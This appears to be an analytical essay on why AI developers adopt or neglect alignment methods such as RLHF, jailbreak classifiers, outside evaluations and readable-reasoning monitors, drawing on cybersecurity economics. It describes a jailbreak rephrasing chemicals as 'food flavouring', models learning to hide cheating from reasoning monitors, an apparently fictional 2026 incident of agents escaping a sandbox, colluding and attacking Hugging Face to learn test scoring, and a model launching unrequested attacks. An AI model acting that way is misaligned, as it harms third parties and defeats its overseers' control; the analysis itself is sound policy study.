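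Because of the selection problem, the cybersecurity record can't establish that sound defences usually spread slowly. It is better evidence about the conditions under which they do, because the fast cases can be compared with the slow ones. Stack canaries and automatic updates spread quickly because one supplier could install them for everybody, they placed almost no burden on users, and each user benefited even if others didn't adopt them. A frontier developer could likewise install an alignment method for all its users. Whether the method would impose little burden, and whether the developer would benefit if its rivals didn't adopt it, depends on the method.

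The list is also biased in the other direction, because all three defences turned out to be worth having. Specialists promoted the password rules too, which by Herley's calculations users were mostly right to ignore. A fair list would include such advice and show how often specialists were wrong about what worked. This matters for AI because the case for making developers use a method would rest largely on specialists' confidence in it.

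## What the economics predicts for alignment methods, and the record to late 2026

Whether a frontier developer uses an alignment method depends largely on how it benefits the developer. The causes of slow adoption in cybersecurity suggest four questions about any method.

| Question | Uptake if the answer is favourable | Uptake if the answer is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm that the method prevents? | The developer or its customers do, so developers adopt it without pressure | Strangers do, so developers adopt it late or in part |
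| Can customers see that the developer uses it? | Yes, so developers advertise it and charge for it | No, so it wins no sales and is easy to cut |
| Does it pay the first developer to adopt it? | Yes, so it spreads one company at a time | Only if rivals adopt it too, so companies wait, or promise and then withdraw |
| What does it cost each time someone uses the AI system? | Almost nothing, so it stays in place | A noticeable share of the bill, so developers keep it for their most dangerous models |

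The questions are not equally important. Stack canaries spread because they added almost no overhead, even though they protected strangers and buyers couldn't see them. Very low overhead can apparently make up for bad answers to the other questions, while high overhead makes those answers matter more.

### When the customer bears the harm

The model of a supplier and competing travel agencies in Tsoy's October 2026 paper covers the case where paying customers suffer from an AI system's mistakes. The participants act in this order:

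1. The supplier decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency bargains with the supplier over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much more training to do with its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell.

Accidents cost only the agencies, so the supplier's only reason to prevent them is that an agency will pay more for a safer model. But the supplier pays to train the model before they bargain, and each agency keeps part of the savings from fewer accidents. The agencies would gain as a group by paying the supplier to do more, but each negotiates separately, so the supplier may do too little to prevent them.

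The agencies tend to do more training than is best for them as a group. Suppose $40,000 of extra training saves an agency $30,000 in accident costs and wins it business worth $20,000 in profit. The agency comes out $10,000 ahead, so it buys the training. If its rivals lose $25,000 in profit as a result, the group is $15,000 worse off. When the supplier does more training, the agencies do less of their own, but the total amount of training never falls.

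Tsoy also considers a law that makes the supplier pay part of the cost of accidents. If an agency expects to lose $100,000 a year to accidents and the law shifts half of that to the supplier, the supplier raises its fee by $50,000 and neither changes how much training it does. In the model, liability changes behaviour only if it adds a cost that neither was paying, such as harm to outsiders. Even then, it can reduce safety spending if training can't prevent most accidents, because the whole business becomes less profitable. A minimum safety standard raises spending, but a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market.

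The model is pure theory and assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. Because it leaves out catastrophic risks, it doesn't apply to a chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon.

### When customers can't see the quality

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested the lemons problem on 330 people recruited online. Each person made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a photo of a mole showed cancer, and earned about ten cents for each correct one. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A good system was right 90% of the time and a lemon 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons.

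Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, but a third of the lemons scored as well as the good systems. In real markets, too, a product can do well on a published test and badly in use. The table shows how often a person could expect to be right, calculated from these numbers. Erlei and colleagues assumed people working alone would be right about 55% of the time.

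| Lemons among the ten | Picking a system at random | Picking one with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

With six lemons, the score makes using an AI system a good bet instead of a bad one. People who saw the score chose fewer lemons. In each block of ten decisions, they got about 1.2 more right than the other groups when there were three lemons, and 0.8 more when there were six. With nine lemons, the score made no clear difference. The score also didn't change how often people used AI. People who didn't see it learned little about how common lemons were, even though they found out after every round whether the answer had been right.

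Another group faced nine lemons but could see exactly which system was good. They earned much more, but delegated only 58% of their decisions, although the good system would nearly always have done better than they did. Even complete information doesn't guarantee that people will use a good product.

The result supports simple labels, but only for qualities that benefit the buyer. Participants lost money whenever they chose a lemon, but customers who learned that a chatbot's maker had skipped its biological safeguards would lose nothing by using it. The experiment also used simulated sellers with fixed prices, so it could not show good products leaving the market, as they do in Akerlof's example.

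### Predictions for five methods

The four questions can be asked about five methods that developers already use.

| Method | Who bears the harm? | Can customers see it? | Does it pay the first adopter? | Cost per use | Predicted uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | Mostly customers | Yes, in every answer | Yes | Almost none | Nearly all developers |
| Classifiers against biological misuse | Strangers | Only when they block something | No | About 24% at first, 1% later | Little at first, more as the cost falls |
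| Outside evaluators | Mostly strangers | Only if someone publishes the results | No, they can delay a release | None, but a cost per model | Partial, on the developer's terms |
| Readable reasoning | Mostly strangers | Usually not | Yes, for now | None for now | High until a cheaper design appears |
| Published safety information | Whoever relies on it | Yes | Only if the news is good | Almost none | Good performers publish, others don't |

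These are not true forecasts, since the outcome for human feedback was well known before anyone could have filled in the table.

### Training from human feedback

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that an AI system could learn a task from people's choices between pairs of examples. OpenAI made language models trained this way the default for its business customers in January 2022, and its rivals followed after ChatGPT appeared that November. The gap of about four and a half years is short by cybersecurity standards, and researchers spent part of it making the method work on language.

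Training with human feedback spread because it made the product better. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size that had not been. The training took less than 2% of the computing power used to build the large model. It worsened results on some standard tests, but the researchers removed most of that loss, so the alignment tax was close to zero.

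Customers reward answers they like, which are not always honest or safe. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its ChatGPT models within days because it flattered people excessively. Users noticed almost at once and complained, which is the kind of pressure Tsoy's model describes. The fast spread of human feedback is therefore good evidence about methods that improve a product, but weak evidence about methods that guard against hidden failures.

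### Classifiers against biological misuse

A classifier here is a smaller AI model that reads a conversation and blocks it if it looks dangerous. It mainly guards against jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get past a model's safety training. Anthropic trained its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of what Claude may and may not discuss. For example, Claude may help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. Anthropic says the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks in its tests from 86% to 4.4%.

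That version increased the computing needed to answer requests by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated this from 1,000 random exchanges with Anthropic's own chatbot by counting how much text each classifier would have to read. The version also led Claude to refuse an extra 0.38% of requests, or 38,000 a day if customers made ten million.

The first version checked the question and the answer separately, and testers found ways past it. For instance, they could tell the model to call a chemical a "food flavouring", so that the answer looked harmless without the question. A single classifier that read both together fixed this but took about 50% more compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how they then reduced the compute. The last column below is a rough calculation from the paper's ratios.

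| Design | Cost compared with the first version | Approximate addition to the cost of answering |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 1 | 24% |
| One classifier that reads both | 1.5 | 36% |
| A small classifier first, and a larger one for what it flags | 0.28 | 6.6% |
| A probe first, and a probe plus a classifier for what it flags | 0.04 | 0.9% |

The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one. It processed everything and passed about 10% to the large one, so running both cost about 43% (33% plus 10%) as much as running the large one on everything. The rest of that step's saving came from newer classifier models and more efficient software.

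The last step reused calculations that Claude had already done. A language model produces long lists of numbers while it works on an answer and normally discards them. A probe is a simple formula that uses those numbers to estimate whether the conversation is harmful, so it adds almost no computation. The probe and the classifier also tended to miss different things, so using both worked better than using either alone.

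Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4 and has cut refusals of harmless requests to 0.05%. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model, so the earlier 24% and the new 1% are not exactly comparable. It is less certain that the new system is also harder to beat. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the first version's rate they would have found about four, so the difference could be luck.

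The fall in cost fits the prediction, but the date of adoption doesn't. *Exstill* (2026) reports that Anthropic put classifiers on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, eight months before it published the cheaper design. Cunningham and colleagues say the original cost limited how widely the company could use them. This suggests that cost mattered, but it didn't stop Anthropic from protecting its most capable model. Anthropic's safety policy called for stronger protection on models that might help someone make biological weapons, so this commitment seems to have led to adoption that market incentives would not have.

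OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also described how they screen conversations. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select what a slower, more thorough one should check, which saves money in the same way. Developers of open-weight models can't easily do this, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the classifier.

### Outside evaluators

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, was then part of another organisation when it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before the model's release in March 2023. British and American government institutes later began testing models as well. The tests mostly protect third parties, but they can delay a release or embarrass the developer. The economics therefore predicts that developers will accept testing when it is convenient and keep control of the conditions.

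The record mostly supports this. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier ones. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI first of nine companies for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a wide range of outside testers. But the same index found that companies' safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle dangerous models, sometimes lacked truly independent audits.

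In most cases the developer still chooses the testers, how long they get and which version they see, much as vendors could hire their own laboratories under the Common Criteria. Customers may also get the results only after a model's release. According to The Next Web, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out a simulated attack nobody asked for in 29% of test runs, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra 25 days earlier.

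### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Many recent models write out their reasoning in plain words before they answer. A model that plans to cheat on a task often writes that down, and a second model can read the notes and flag it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that a monitor that read the notes caught much more cheating than one that saw only the model's actions. When they trained a model to avoid suspicious notes, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention.

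Readable reasoning currently costs developers nothing extra, because these models solve hard problems by writing out steps. It is a by-product, as memory safety was for programmers who chose Java to avoid managing memory by hand. More than 40 researchers from rival companies and elsewhere warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this readability might not last. Models with new designs might reason in lists of numbers that nobody can read, or ordinary training might gradually turn the written steps into a shorthand that people can't follow.

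Suppose a model that reasoned without words could give the same answers with 30% less computing power. A developer that spent $1 billion a year on answering requests would give up $300 million a year in savings by keeping its model's reasoning readable. If its rivals had already switched, it would also have to charge more than they did. Customers would hardly notice whether the reasoning was readable, since OpenAI, for one, has hidden its models' full reasoning from them since 2024, partly to protect itself from competitors. A developer could justify the expense if all the others agreed to bear it too, so this is a first-adopter problem, though it has not yet become pressing.

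Some safety specialists doubt how useful the notes are. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected that "detection is not prevention". Detecting a problem does little good if nobody stops the model in time.

### Published safety information

A company that publishes its test results and safety rules lets customers, journalists and regulators compare it with its rivals. Publishing costs little, and economists predict that the best companies will do it first and the rest will follow, because buyers will assume the worst about any company that stays silent.

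The leading companies do publish more. The Future of Life Institute gave these grades for information sharing in July 2026, on a scale from A (best) to F (worst). The last two columns show the overall grades from that edition and the previous one.

| Company | Information sharing, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B- | C+ | C |
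| Google DeepMind | B- | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | D | F |
| Mistral | D- | Not graded | F |

The top three companies scored highest on information sharing, which costs less than doing the safety work itself, and lowest on protection against the most extreme dangers, where no company scored above D+.

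But the other companies have not followed. Hardin (2025), in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, a news release about the index, reported incremental progress at some companies in July 2025. A year later, four companies' overall grades had fallen since the previous edition and only one had risen. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, fell more steeply, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the fall came from adding harder questions and new companies.

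The Future of Life Institute's grades are the opinions of seven reviewers, and the institute campaigns for tighter control of AI. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, and Mistral said that the framework didn't suit a maker of downloadable models. The direction of both indexes is still evidence against the idea that silence hurts a company. If customers assumed the worst about a company that said nothing, more companies would have answered a free survey.

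### Whether a shock changes behaviour

Security specialists had often seen organisations adopt a known defence soon after a well-publicised attack. AI had such an attack in July 2026, when AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of an OpenAI test of their hacking abilities and into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored.

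Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI and Anthropic then made changes much faster than they had before.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI says that it has paused some of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run remains on hold for ten more days |
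| 31 August | Anthropic says that it has halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing Astra, with a system that watches for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools |
| 12 September | Anthropic promises to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive says it will do the same |
| 25 September | OpenAI has paused other training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent slipped past its controls five days earlier |
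| 28 September | Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI has shelved the planned October release of its next model |

The monitoring of Astra is the most telling of these changes. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI applied it to every use of tools by outside customers and said it took significant computing power. Like the administrators who patched only after Slapper, OpenAI apparently did not commit this computing power until after an attack.

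OpenAI had also been tightening its controls because Astra was the first model it placed in its highest category for hacking ability, so the incident explains only part of the change. The effect also varied between companies. Anthropic responded partly by stopping outside tests, the opposite of what one would want in the long run, although it promised more access two weeks later. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry had no need to slow down, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. The law required none of these changes, and the same executives could reverse them.

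The shock was effective in a case where a named victim could investigate the harm and speak publicly. A failure with no identifiable victim would be less likely to have the same effect. The developers also got their warning with unusually little harm, since the incident did much less damage than WannaCry.

### Promises and laws

Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to stop developing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is an example of the first-adopter problem, because if only one developer pauses, its rivals carry on and the danger remains.

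The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or cancelled their pledges to stop, as Anthropic had, some by making the pledge depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that was eroding before governments had built anything lasting to replace it. OpenAI's pauses that summer show that a company can stop without a pledge when the danger is recent and embarrassing enough.

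On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board safety committee. Because all the main American rivals signed at once, it could in principle solve the problem that undermined the separate pledges. But nobody can enforce it in court. It resembles CISA's Secure by Design pledge, except that customers could at least compare the progress companies reported under the CISA pledge.

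Legal duties are harder to abandon, though they cover less than their supporters wanted.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, test models, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
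| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

A company with revenue of $20 billion a year earns $1 million in less than half an hour, so California's fine is tiny next to the value of an early release. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million. The state laws also mostly require companies to write, publish and follow their own rules. This makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company can still promise less, as Anthropic did in February.

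Even so, the laws seem to have had some effect before anyone paid a fine. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but all except xAI had also weakened their pledges to stop. It said the frameworks had "weak teeth" because some did not set measurable limits or clearly specify who could halt a release. The laws mainly required documents, and the companies produced them. CISA's patching deadlines worked better because they listed which flaws to fix and by when.

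### Where the predictions failed

The biggest failure is that the four questions have the same answers for every company, while the companies behave very differently. Anthropic and xAI sell similar products to similar customers in the same country, yet Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing and xAI got a D. Incentives can't explain that gap unless they differ in ways the questions miss. Managers' beliefs probably matter, as do the staff a company hires and what it has told staff and investors about safety.

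Developers have also paid more to protect strangers than the questions implied they would. Anthropic used its classifiers while they were still expensive, and OpenAI accepted a large bill for monitoring Astra. One explanation is that, unlike the owner of an infected home computer, a developer whose model helped cause an epidemic might face lawsuits and a government ban, so it has its own reason to avoid the disaster. Both companies have plenty of money and public attention, and a smaller developer might decide differently.

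Visibility mattered less than the lemons argument suggests. Customers can easily see whether a company publishes safety information, yet five of the nine companies got a D or D- on that measure in July 2026. Customers reward openness only if they both have the information and care about it, and Home Depot's shoppers apparently didn't care.

Other predictions are still open, and two of them could clearly be proved wrong. If cost limited the use of classifiers, developers that control access to their models should extend classifiers to more models and subjects now that they add about 1% to costs. If a cheaper design for reasoning appears and the main developers reject it to keep their models' reasoning readable, without a law or agreement requiring them to, then competition is a weaker force in AI than it was in security.
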